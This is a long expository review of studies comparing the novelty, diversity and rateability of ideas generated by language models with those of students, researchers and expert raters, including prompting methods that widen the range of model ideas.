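The same test shows that ratings of single ideas are imprecise. Across the 200 ideas, the scores of the original and rewritten versions had a correlation of only 0.53, although the content was meant to be the same. Luck therefore played a large part in which ideas made the top 40. It would have affected students and GPT-4 alike, so it can't easily explain a split of 35 to 5. But a manager who picked the top idea from such a survey should not be very confident in it.

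The raters found the students' ideas more novel than GPT-4's, by about four points when GPT-4 was given no examples and about five when it was given some. This lead is statistically clear but small on a scale where 25 percent means slightly novel and 50 percent means moderately novel. It may be an underestimate, because the students' ideas were at least two years old when the raters saw them, and any similar products released since then would have made them look less novel.

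The consumers rated GPT-4's ideas as better but slightly less new. Novelty seemed to matter little to them, since its correlation with purchase intent across the 400 ideas was −0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Research proposals from specialists and from a model

Scientists are expected to value novelty, and they know more than most people do about what already exists in their field. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. Of these, 49 wrote one research proposal each and 79 reviewed proposals; 24 did both, but nobody reviewed their own. The writers each got $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best, and spent an average of five and a half hours on their proposals.

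The researchers designed much of the study to keep reviewers from reacting to anything but the idea. All proposals were about prompting, which means changing a language model's instructions to get better results. Each writer chose one of seven topics, such as factual accuracy or computer code, and the researchers produced a model idea on the same topic, so the two sets had exactly the same mix of topics. All proposals followed one template, from the problem statement to a fallback plan in case the experiment failed. A language model then rewrote them in a uniform style, and Si checked that the human ones had kept their content. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten model proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

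The model's proposals came from an agent, a program that takes a language model through a series of steps. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024:

1. The agent searched a database of scientific papers for work on the topic, stopping at 120 papers, and ranked what it found.
2. It wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic. Each prompt contained ten of the top-ranked papers and the titles of the ideas so far, with a request not to repeat them.
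3. A program removed every idea whose embedding similarity to another was above 0.8.
4. The model compared the remaining ideas in pairs over five rounds, as in a chess tournament where players meet others with similar scores, and the ideas with the most wins came out on top.

Reviewers saw three groups of 49 proposals each: the specialists' own, the agent's top-ranked ones, and those Si picked by hand from the agent's output. Only 17 of Si's picks were also in the agent's top-ranked group. Two to four reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 10, without knowing which group it belonged to.

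| Mean score | Specialists | Agent's choice | Si's choice from the agent's ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The model's ideas scored 0.8 points higher on novelty than the specialists' ideas. This is the study's main result, and it held whether the analysis counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The model's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, and although a gap of that size could easily be chance, the reviewers' comments were consistent with it. They complained that some of the model's proposals were vague about how to carry out a step, used unsuitable datasets or called for retraining a model with 176 billion parameters. They found the specialists' ideas better grounded in existing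 work and more often a small step beyond it.

The agent's ideas were newer but not clearly better. The ones it chose itself had almost the same overall score as the specialists' proposals. The ones Si chose scored higher, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance when each idea counted once. The overall score correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). That is a questionable way to judge plans for experiments, especially since Si and colleagues intended from the start to have people carry some of them out.

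The specialists also didn't submit their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43 percent of the ideas they had worked on, close to their own median. The agent's 49 proposals were chosen as the best of a large pool. Generating many ideas and selecting among them is a fair use of a model's speed, since anyone who uses one can do the same. But the result compares a model's selected ideas with specialists' ordinary ones, whereas Terwiesch and colleagues compared a random sample of student ideas with GPT-4's unselected output.

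Only about 200 of the agent's 4,000 ideas per topic remained after duplicates were removed. The share of new ideas in each batch fell until the number of distinct ideas hardly grew, even though the prompt included an instruction to avoid repetition. Across seven topics, the 49 proposals came from roughly 1,400 distinct ideas, so about one in 29 became a proposal.

### How far the reviewers agreed, and whether models could replace them

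Si and colleagues measured agreement by splitting each proposal's reviewers in half. They used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarter of the proposals, then checked how often the other half put those proposals on the same side. The two halves agreed 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The same measure gave 66.0 percent for 2021 reviewers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 71.9 percent for 2024 submissions about language models to ICLR, another such conference. Conference reviewers have the advantage of seeing finished papers with results.

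The finding on novelty still stands despite such weak agreement. With enough reviews, and here there were 298, a difference between group averages can be reliable even when the scores of individual proposals are not. But readers can conclude little from any one proposal's score.

Si and colleagues tested model judges on the same task, measuring how well each judge's scores separated the reviewers' top quarter of proposals from their bottom quarter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comparing proposals in pairs, did best with 53.3 percent. GPT-4o reached 50.0 percent when it scored proposals directly and 45.0 percent when it compared them in pairs. The automatic reviewer from another system, The AI Scientist, reached 43.3 percent. They conclude that models cannot yet evaluate ideas reliably.

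The conclusion was reasonable for 2024, but the test is too small to rank the judges. All the models' figures are multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests that they rest on about 60 proposals. The margin of error would then be about 13 points either way, so none of these judges is clearly different from chance or clearly worse than the human reviewers, who scored 56.1 percent. Claude's results on two tasks are more telling. The researchers selected it using pairs of ICLR submissions rewritten as proposals, where it chose the accepted paper 71.4 percent of the time, but it did little better than guessing on new ideas.

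### Does the novelty survive a search of the literature?

A reviewer who calls an idea novel may only mean that it is new to them. Si and colleagues' reviewers did some checking. They spent an average of 32 minutes on each review, and in 80 of the 298 reviews they linked to existing papers to show that a method was not new. But nobody had asked them to search for an idea's source.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that each of 50 research documents written by models was plagiarised, and to look for the paper it came from. Forty of the documents came from Si and colleagues' agent, and the others from The AI Scientist, which writes whole papers by itself. Experts often spent more than an hour on one document. They scored each from 1, completely novel, to 5, a copy whose method matched an existing one step for step. A 4 meant substantial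 borrowing from a few papers. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the supposed sources' authors to ask whether they agreed.

This check confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24 percent). The share was 36 percent when cases that the source authors had not confirmed were included. Only two documents received a 1. The copying consisted of describing known methods in new terms without citing the originals, and none of it was word for word.

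By a rough calculation, this could erase the agent's lead in novelty in Si and colleagues' study. Suppose that 24 percent of the agent's proposals were of this kind, and that reviewers gave them average novelty scores but would have given them a 2 had they known the source. The agent's mean would then drop from 5.64 to about 4.77, just below the specialists' 4.84, as long as the same search did not lower the specialists' scores too.

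The weak point is that no expert searched for the sources of human proposals. One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that without such a control group, no one can tell whether 24 percent is unusual. In reply, Gupta and Pruthi offered a substitute, using a language model to collect complaints of copying from ordinary peer reviews of human papers at four conferences in 2016 and 2017. They found serious complaints for between 0.8 and 6.3 percent of the papers. But those reviewers were not looking for plagiarism, and Gupta and Pruthi themselves argue that experts miss it unless told to look. If so, the substitute must undercount copying by people.

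Reviewers raised other doubts. Experts who presume plagiarism may see it in a loose resemblance, though checking with the source authors partly guards against this. Most of the experts chose the three of five documents that were closest to their own speciality, which made them better at finding sources but made the sample less random. Gupta, one of the 13 experts, had examined ten documents before the main study and given six of them a 4 or more. The sample is also small, so the interval around 24 percent runs from about 14 to 37 percent. The team behind The AI Scientist has responded that many of the overlaps are missing citations of a kind that human authors also omit.

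These objections cast doubt on the exact rate, but not on the basic finding that many ideas specialists might accept as novel had already been published. A fair test would mix human and model proposals, hide their source, and have experts search the literature equally hard for earlier versions of each.

Software could not replace the experts in detecting copied ideas. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write 480 proposals that deliberately copied a known paper, then tried to detect the copying with language models, a literature search system and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker. None was accurate enough unless it was given the source paper. The hard part was finding that paper among all published papers, which an automatic test of novelty also has to do.

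Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that one paper written entirely by The AI Scientist scored above the average acceptance threshold at a conference workshop, where the bar is lower than at the main conference. The score is a sign of competent work, but it doesn't settle whether the idea was new, because workshop reviewers don't have an hour to look for a hidden source.

### Why consumers and researchers disagreed about novelty

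The consumers found GPT-4's products slightly less new than the students', while the researchers found Claude's proposals newer than the specialists'. The difference between the models might explain these results, but nearly everything else about the two studies differed as well.

The instructions probably mattered most. GPT-4 received a classroom assignment that didn't explicitly ask for novel or creative ideas, and every idea it wrote went into the sample. Si and colleagues' agent received recent papers and instructions not to copy or build on them, then wrote thousands of ideas and submitted a small selection. Ideas from a system that is given existing work and told to avoid it should look more original, at least to readers who know the same papers.

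The studies also compared the models with different kinds of people. A specialist who has to propose a workable experiment will often extend a method that other specialists know, and a reviewer from the same field will recognise it at once. One specialist's proposal on multilingual models, "Translation with LLMs through Prompting with Long-Form Context", got an average overall score of 4. The agent's proposal on the same topic, "Linguistic Pivot Constellation", got 6.7, although a reviewer could not work out how to perform one of its steps. Unfamiliar terms can make an idea look newer than it is, and a uniform writing style does not remove them. The students had no shared literature to build on. They drew on annoyances from their own lives, and a rater may never have seen a product that addresses some of these.

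Consumers also judged the novelty of product ideas against products they had seen, while reviewers judged research ideas against papers they had read. Anyone of college age has seen thousands of cheap products, so a consumer can easily think of something similar to a laptop stand. Prompting was a young field in 2024, and a reviewer who has read a few hundred papers on it may not know of an earlier paper with the same idea.

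The type of task does not by itself determine whether models' ideas are more novel than people's. Terwiesch and colleagues cite a study by Joosten and colleagues in which ChatGPT's ideas for sustainable packaging were rated more novel than professionals' ideas, though by only one expert. They also cite a contest for business ideas about reuse and recycling, where solutions produced with AI were less novel than people's. To find out how much the instructions matter, researchers could give a current model the students' assignment twice, once unchanged and once with a list of existing products and a request to avoid them, and show both sets of ideas to the same consumers.

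## Do models widen or narrow the range of ideas?

A model can write good individual ideas and still give everyone similar ones. Many studies compare a set of ideas from a model with a set from people, which shows what would happen if the model replaced the people. Other studies compare people who used a model with people who did not, which shows what happens when everyone in a group uses the same tool. A model expands people's perspectives when it produces ideas they don't already have, but neither comparison measures this added coverage.

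### A model's set against people's

Terwiesch and colleagues compared the diversity of their 200 student ideas with that of GPT-4's ideas. They scored each set by the average embedding similarity between its ideas, so a lower score means a more diverse set. The book holder, laptop riser and bottle strap from the earlier example would score 0.3 as a set.

The students' ideas scored 0.22, while GPT-4's scored 0.41 without examples and 0.43 with six, even though its prompts included its earlier ideas, or short summaries of them, and a request for different ones. The students had first worked independently. Most of the gap remained after the rewriting test described earlier, so writing style explains little of it.

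Students and GPT-4 also tended to produce different kinds of ideas. When the researchers split all 400 ideas at the median for purchase intent and for novelty, students and GPT-4 each had 48 ideas in the upper half on both measures. GPT-4 had more ideas in the upper half for purchase intent only (74, against the students' 30), while the students had more in the upper half for novelty only (69, against GPT-4's 34).

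Terwiesch and colleagues then reanalysed data from three other studies, which covered business ideas for reuse and recycling, answers to a test about the consequences of unlikely events, and new uses for objects. The models' ideas were more alike than people's in every comparison, and two other measures of diversity gave the same result, but the size of the gap varied widely. For new uses for objects, average similarity was 0.17 for people and 0.19 for GPT-3. For problems that a recycling business might solve, it was 0.25 for people and between 0.45 and 0.64 with GPT-4, depending on the prompt.

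### Are newer models more diverse?

On the student-product task, several later models produced ideas almost as diverse as the students'. Diversity here is 1 minus similarity, so a higher score means more varied ideas. The students scored 0.773 and the original GPT-4 scored 0.585. GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, scored 0.756, and Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek R1, both from early 2025, scored 0.752. But OpenAI's o3-mini, released at about the same time, scored only 0.495, because a large share of its ideas were desk organisers.

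Models from 2026 do not continue the improvement. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o for ten fitness products each. They distrusted embeddings as the main measure of similarity because the scores can depend too much on how ideas are described. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit every day scored only 0.37 because the wording differed. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope from the model scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app.

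Deng and colleagues therefore had a model sort each idea by fitness goal, psychological need and product form. A portable dumbbell set for holidays, for instance, counts as strength, convenience and traditional equipment. The three features have 28 categories in total, which make 810 possible combinations. People's ideas covered 208 of these, GPT-4o's covered 89 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's covered 63. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers ran in August 2026, covered 68.

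The narrowing is clearest in the first idea of each session. Ten people's first ideas covered 14.3 categories on average, against 8.7 for ten sessions of GPT-4o and 4.2 for ten sessions of GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten identical ideas would cover three categories, one for each feature, so GPT-5.6 Sol began almost every session with nearly the same idea.

This helps reconcile the two studies. Terwiesch and colleagues drew most of their samples from long sessions, in which the model had its earlier ideas in context and could produce different ones. When they had GPT-4o write only one idea per session, the diversity of its ideas fell from 0.679 to 0.452. Most people also use these models in separate sessions, which don't contain other users' ideas.

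### When many people use the same model

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an online study in which people wrote short stories, some with story ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with the model's ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and less creative writers gained the most. But these stories were more similar to each other than the stories people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the model but the group produces a narrower range of stories.

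Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch found a similar pattern in 2025 when they reanalysed experiments by Lee and Chung, in which people who used ChatGPT produced more original and useful ideas than people who worked alone or with a search engine. When the task was to invent a toy from a brick and a fan, 94 percent of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with others in concept, according to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*. Penn Today reports that all the ideas from people without ChatGPT were unique. Nine ChatGPT users chose the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle", according to *Study: ChatGPT's creativity gap* (Axios, 2025). The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the figures describe older models.

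The share of unique ideas also depends on how many ideas there are. Under this measure, two ideas belong to the same concept if their embedding similarity exceeds a threshold or if a chain of similar ideas connects them, so a larger set contains more possible links. When Deng and colleagues applied the measure to their fitness products, 48 percent of GPT-4o's 990 ideas counted as unique concepts, but the share was 86 percent in random samples of 100 of those ideas. People's share was about 99 percent in both cases. A figure such as 94 percent describes one task and one set of ideas, and it would change with the size of that set.

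Citing a 2025 reply by Lee and Chung, Terwiesch and colleagues acknowledge that the original experiments used everyday tasks and aimed to measure individual creativity, not the diversity of a group's ideas. They agree that researchers still need to establish when models reduce diversity.

Seeing a model's ideas does not always narrow the range of ideas people produce. In an experiment with more than 800 participants, people saw example ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants before writing one of their own. Seeing many ChatGPT examples made the group's ideas more diverse over time, though individual ideas were no more creative. In the toy and story experiments, by contrast, the model helped people with what they were writing.

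Something like the social dilemma may already affect science. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which Hao and colleagues analyzed 41 million research papers and found that scientists who used AI tools were more productive, but that the range of topics shrank. Because scientists choose whether to use these tools, this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment would be.

### Do different models have the same ideas?

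Having group members use different models may not widen their range of ideas much, because different models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from each of 25 models. For 79 percent of the requests, a model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82.

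Some overlaps were word for word. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two models gave the same motto for a social media page about success, but both were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so that match is weak evidence that models from different companies overlap.

These similarities are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers would be if they expressed different ideas on the same subject. Jiang and colleagues compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2, but they say in the current version of their paper that this is only a guide to the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sought a fairer baseline by measuring pairs of answers that responded to the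 same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Depending on how they identified different ideas, 20 to 32 percent of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61 percent of all pairs of answers to the same request were above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. So the models converge, but a good part of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question in the same style.

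In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues described the models' metaphors for time as falling into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues labelled what each answer compared time to. Of the answers from 43 of the original models, 90 percent used a river, only 3 percent used weaving, and the rest used many rarer comparisons. The answers are, if anything, more concentrated than two groups of similar size would be, but they also show that the models can produce alternatives.

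Neither study shows that people would do better, because neither has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a crowd might well do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but dropped the data because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The student ideas from 2021 are unusually valuable because they are less likely to have this problem.

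Studies that do include people support the idea that different models give similar answers. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after accounting for differences in how the answers were structured. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) reports that on the test that asks for unrelated nouns, more than 90 percent of the models' lists included "ocean".

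### Why the ideas converge

One proposed cause of the narrow range of ideas is that a model learns from the writing of millions of people at once, whereas each person knows a small and peculiar part of what humanity knows. Deng and colleagues imagine a birdwatcher who proposes a hiking app that follows migration routes, and a software engineer who proposes a fitness game. A model's training data cover both birds and software, but every session starts from the same overall probabilities, in which such ideas are rare. Meincke gave Knowledge at Wharton the same explanation, saying that the ideas "all come from the same underlying distribution". This explanation predicts the narrow range of first ideas, but Deng and colleagues did not train any models, so they could not show that the training data are responsible.

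A second proposed cause is preference training, in which developers take a model that has learned to continue text and train it further towards answers that human raters prefer. If most raters like a safe answer slightly better than an odd one, the safe answer becomes more likely every time. *Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an established cause and cites earlier experiments, including one by West and Potts, who found that models without such training beat models with it at randomness and creativity. Of the causes that arise in training, this one has the most direct evidence. That evidence doesn't show that preference training explains the whole gap in product ideas, because Deng and colleagues and Terwiesch and colleagues tested only finished models when they studied that gap.

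Jiang and colleagues suggest that models from different companies may resemble each other because developers train them on overlapping collections of text or on text that other models wrote. They could not test either possibility because the companies keep the details of their training secret.

Within a session, early ideas also constrain later ones. A model writes each new idea as a continuation of everything before it, so if the first idea uses sensors and tracking, later ideas are more likely to use sensors too. Deng and colleagues counted how many new categories each further idea added. GPT-4o and people both added 1.02 per idea, out of a possible three. People therefore repeat themes about as much as GPT-4o does, and the difference in diversity comes almost entirely from the ideas they start with.

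Temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely next piece of text, explains little. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 increased GPT-4o's combinations only from 89 to 97, and at 2.0 the text was often incoherent.

### Ways to raise diversity

Mixing models is the simplest remedy for a narrow range of ideas. When Terwiesch and colleagues drew 25 ideas from each of four models, the mixture had a diversity of 0.763, which was statistically indistinguishable from the students' 0.773. GPT-4 Turbo alone reached 0.756, so the mixture's main advantage is that users don't have to find out beforehand which model is the most diverse.

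They also tried several ways of prompting a single model, GPT-4o:

| Method | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students, for comparison | 0.773 |
| A random student persona for each session | 0.757 |
| A new solution to a problem that a student had identified | 0.739 |
| A random design constraint for each session | 0.735 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 0.698 |
| A random Shakespeare sonnet before the task | 0.686 |
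| Plain prompt | 0.679 |
| Making each idea bolder, twice | 0.575 |

A persona is a short description of someone whose role the model should take, such as a nursing student on night shifts. A constraint might require the product to fold flat into an envelope. Personas and constraints both give each session a different starting point related to the task. The sonnets also made each session different, but they had nothing to do with products and barely helped. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because GPT-4o kept adding the same supposedly bold features, especially scents. The method that began with students' problems did well, but part of its diversity came from the students.

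Stranger prompts did not reliably work better. Personas such as a Mars colonist or a sentient cloud produced less diverse ideas than ordinary students did. Among constraints, extreme but possible ones, such as requiring a product to fit inside a walnut shell, worked best. Surreal ones, such as requiring a product to be made of solidified moonlight, did worse. In the data on recycling businesses, GPT-4's ideas were more alike with random personas than without them in all four comparisons.

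Deng and colleagues combined personas with a step-by-step prompt that has the model list short titles, make them bolder and more different from each other, and then write full ideas. They tested personas of well-known fitness entrepreneurs and of ordinary people drawn at random from a public collection, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. The table gives the number of combinations covered by up to 990 ideas, which was 208 for people.

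| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89 | 68 | 63 |
| Step-by-step | 162 | 144 | 135 |
| Entrepreneur personas | 164 | 172 | 196 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 198 | 215 |
| Ordinary personas, step-by-step | 264 | 263 | 274 |

With all three models, combining personas with the step-by-step prompt produced a wider range of ideas than people did. Personas made the starting points more varied but also kept each session closer to one theme. The step-by-step prompt more than made up for that. Some of the prompt's effect came from having the model write all ten ideas at once. Adding the prompt to personas helped less when the model wrote the ideas one at a time.

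People gained nothing from a similar procedure, and Deng and colleagues suggest that models can abandon a line of thought more easily. But the model had to make its ideas more distinct from each other, whereas people had to make each idea as different as possible from its first version. A person could do this perfectly and still end up with ten similar ideas.

Moon and colleagues searched for personas that differ from each other as much as possible. Their program starts with a pool of personas, has a model rewrite those that already differ greatly from the rest, and keeps the new ones that differ even more. On the Alternative Uses Task, the resulting personas raised the diversity of answers by 79 percent and their originality by 26 percent compared with the task alone. Gemma 4 wrote all the answers and another model judged them, so the increase in originality may partly reflect how the second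 model scores answers.

Brainwriting, the method from the classroom study, also works among copies of a model. *Structured Creativity Methods for Multi-Agent LLMs*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, compares it with two other methods that people use in groups. Three models worked on five tasks, either as four separate instances or as one instance that played all the roles. Brainwriting among separate instances received the highest originality scores, and a single instance achieved about 70 percent of the gain. The other two methods brought no significant improvement, and usefulness did not differ significantly. Five models gave all the scores, and the originality scores do not show whether the ideas in a set differ from each other.

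Even rewording a request can widen the range of ideas, but the gain may be smaller than it looks. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors using several wordings, such as one telling the model to answer as a poet who avoids clichés. Embedding measures of diversity rose sharply, and the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. But the effective number of ideas, which counts common ideas more heavily than rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The labelling model also failed to classify about twice as many answers as before, so the change in ideas is hard to measure.

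None of these experiments had people rate the quality of the more diverse ideas. A company that wants varied products would still have to check how many of the additional ideas would sell.

### What a model adds to people's ideas

Terwiesch and colleagues came closest to measuring coverage, by testing how well a growing pool of GPT-4o's ideas matched the students' 200. The average distance from a student idea to the nearest model idea fell from 0.546 with 100 model ideas to 0.478 with 1,000. It was still falling at 1,000, so more ideas would probably have covered more of the students' range. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711, so some student ideas remained far from anything in a pool five times the size of theirs.

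The researchers describe the result as close to human-level coverage, but they give no human figure to compare it with. They had several hundred student ideas and used only 200, so they could have measured how close the remaining ideas came to those 200. Without that figure, we can't tell whether 0.478 is nearly as good as what another group of students would score or much worse.

The student ideas that GPT-4 missed were less attractive on average. For every 0.1 of extra distance between a student idea and GPT-4's nearest one, purchase intent was about three points lower. But distance accounted for only 8 percent of the variation in purchase intent, so some of the distant ideas were still good, and a company that relied on GPT-4 alone would miss them.

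This measure cannot detect ideas that only the model had, but a map of the idea space gives a first hint of them. When the researchers used more eccentric personas and constraints, GPT-4o's ideas moved away from the students' and formed clusters in areas where students had few ideas. However, a flat map distorts distances between vectors with hundreds of dimensions, and the researchers used it only as an illustration.

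The fitness products provide firmer evidence, although Deng and colleagues did not analyse them for this purpose. People's ideas covered 208 combinations. GPT-4o with ordinary personas and the step-by-step prompt covered 264, so at least 56 of its combinations did not appear in people's ideas. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol added at least 55 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at least 66. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o covered only 89, and people's ideas could have included all of them.

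A well-prompted model can add kinds of ideas that a group of 99 people did not produce. Another 99 people would have added some too, and the study does not show how many. Some of the extra combinations may be sorting errors, because two models that sorted the same ideas gave the same label 77 percent of the time. Nobody rated the ideas, so others may be products that people had thought of and rejected.

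## How closely do models' ratings agree with experts' ratings?

When a model produces a thousand ideas, few organisations can pay experts to read them all. A model judge could rate some of them instead if it agreed with the experts about as closely as another expert would. The agreement among the experts themselves gives an estimate of how closely another expert would agree with them.

### What one more expert would score

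Suppose that *k* experts rate a set of ideas, and that the scores of any two of them correlate at *r*. Put every expert's scores on a common scale with a variance of 1. The covariance between any two experts is then *r*, and so is the covariance between a new, equally good expert and the average of the *k*. The average itself has a variance of (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*, which is below 1 unless the experts agree perfectly. Dividing the covariance by the square root of this variance gives the new expert's correlation with the average:

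r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

If three experts' ratings correlate with each other at 0.57, a comparable fourth expert's ratings should correlate with the average of the three at 0.57 × 1.73 / √2.14, or about 0.67. A perfect judge, whose scores captured exactly what the experts' ratings have in common, would reach 0.89.

| | Correlation with a single expert | Correlation with the average of three |
|---|---|---|
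| One more expert | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Perfect judge | 0.75 | 0.89 |

In this case, any judge's correlation with the experts is 1.18 times as high when measured against their average rating instead of their individual ratings. A study therefore makes a model look better than it is if it compares the model with the experts' average but compares the experts only with each other.

### Short answers in creativity tests

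Moon and colleagues, who used personas to diversify models' ideas, published enough detail to show the size of this effect. They tested their judge, a fairly small model called Qwen3.6-27B, on 139 answers to the Alternative Uses Task, each scored by two human raters. The last row of the table comes from the formula above and is approximate, because the formula is for Pearson correlations and these are rank correlations.

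| | Originality | Usefulness | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with each rater, on average | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| The two raters with each other | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Model with the raters' average | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Expected for a third rater with the average | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Moon and colleagues compare the third row with the second and put the model at 95 percent of the human level for originality. Like-for-like comparisons give 86 or 87 percent, whether the standard is single raters or their average. For surprise, the model reaches about 65 percent. Chance could explain part of the small shortfall on originality, but the shortfall on surprise is too large for that.

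The wrong comparison can also make a model look worse than it is. Moon and colleagues tested the same judge on 750 chatbot responses, each rated for quality by about 25 people. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with the average human rating, while two halves of the human panel correlated at 0.62. But each half averages the ratings of about a dozen people. A correlation of 0.62 between the halves implies that two individual raters would correlate at only about 0.12, and that one person would correlate with the average of all 25 at about 0.30. The model did roughly half as well as one person, which is poor, but that gap is much smaller than the one between 0.16 and 0.62.

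Qwen3.6-27B had no special training for the task, but other scorers learn from human ratings. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes the best known of these, OCSAI. Organisciak and colleagues made it in 2023 by fine-tuning GPT-3 (training it further) on 27,217 human-rated answers to the Alternative Uses Task from nine datasets. OCSAI's scores correlated with human ratings at up to 0.81, compared with 0.20 for semantic distance, the older automatic measure. Open Creativity Scoring, the project that offers the scorer online, describes 0.81 as close to the agreement among human raters. The current version uses GPT-4.1-mini and works across languages, according to the project's *Score with Ocsai*.

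Specially trained scorers do not always match human ratings better than general models do. Domanti and colleagues cite a comparison by Saretzki and colleagues that used answers written by people. OCSAI's ratings were closest to those of the human raters, but GPT-4 came second without fine-tuning, ahead of CLAUS, a scorer trained on 136,621 answers in 12 languages.

A trained scorer can also do much worse on new material. Domanti and colleagues tested one such scorer, OCSAI, on 4,813 Italian answers that proposed new uses for a shoe or a fork. Psychology students wrote 1,265 of the answers, and ChatGPT-4o wrote the rest. Two university students, trained until they agreed closely with experts, rated all the answers with a reliability of 0.93. OCSAI's scores had a correlation of 0.28 with their ratings across all the answers, and 0.59 on the psychology students' answers alone.

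The narrow range of the two raters' scores probably explains a good part of these low figures, whereas disagreement between the raters can't explain them. On a scale from 1 to 5, 94 percent of all scores were exactly 2, so the correlation depends on whether OCSAI recognised the few hundred exceptions. The raters' scores for ChatGPT's answers varied especially little, with 98 percent between 1 and 2. OCSAI also gave ChatGPT's answers a higher average score than people's answers, while the human raters placed them between those of the more creative and the less creative students.

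### What GPT-4 needed to match experts moderately

Most companies want to know which proposals deserve a closer look, and they usually start with a general model rather than one trained to score ideas. *Evaluating Creative Output With Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared GPT-4's ratings of ideas with experts' ratings under different prompts. GPT-4 reached moderate agreement only when the prompt contained both a rating framework and a range of graded examples.

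A framework probably helps by specifying which qualities count, so that the model doesn't reward an idea for being exciting when the experts want something practical. Graded examples probably help by showing how good an idea has to be to earn each score, which a written definition conveys poorly. The classroom study, where GPT-4's total scores correlated at 0.556 with the experts', also relied on definitions that its researchers had refined over several rounds.

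Somebody has to grade the examples first, so using a model as a judge saves less work than it seems to. *Evaluating Creative Output With Generative Artificial Intelligence* recommends that organisations build a database of ideas they have already evaluated and draw the examples from it. A company that regularly collects ideas on similar problems could do this easily, but one facing a new kind of problem would need its experts to rate a first batch.

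### Research ideas

For research ideas, agreement between models and experts ranges from almost none to about as much as experts have with each other. It was among the lowest for *SCI-IDEA*, a system that proposes research ideas for individual computer scientists. Its developers had GPT-4.1 score the ideas and compared the scores with those of 15 experts at doctoral level. The correlations were between 0.02 and 0.17, none of them statistically significant. GPT-4.1's scores were also 3 to 4 points too high on a 10-point scale.

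Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, had more success with a judge that rates only novelty and searches the literature first. They needed it to test a method that finds solutions to a problem by looking for similar problems in distant fields. The scorer works in four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes three queries for a database of scientific papers.
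2. Each query returns up to 15 papers.
3. A program ranks these papers by embedding similarity to the idea and keeps the top ten.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the idea and the ten papers and scores novelty from 1 to 10.

Shen and colleagues checked the scorer on 98 of the proposals from Si and colleagues' study, 49 by specialists and 49 by the agent. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the reviewers' average novelty scores. The correlation was 0.43 with the harshest review of each proposal, but only 0.25 with the most generous one.

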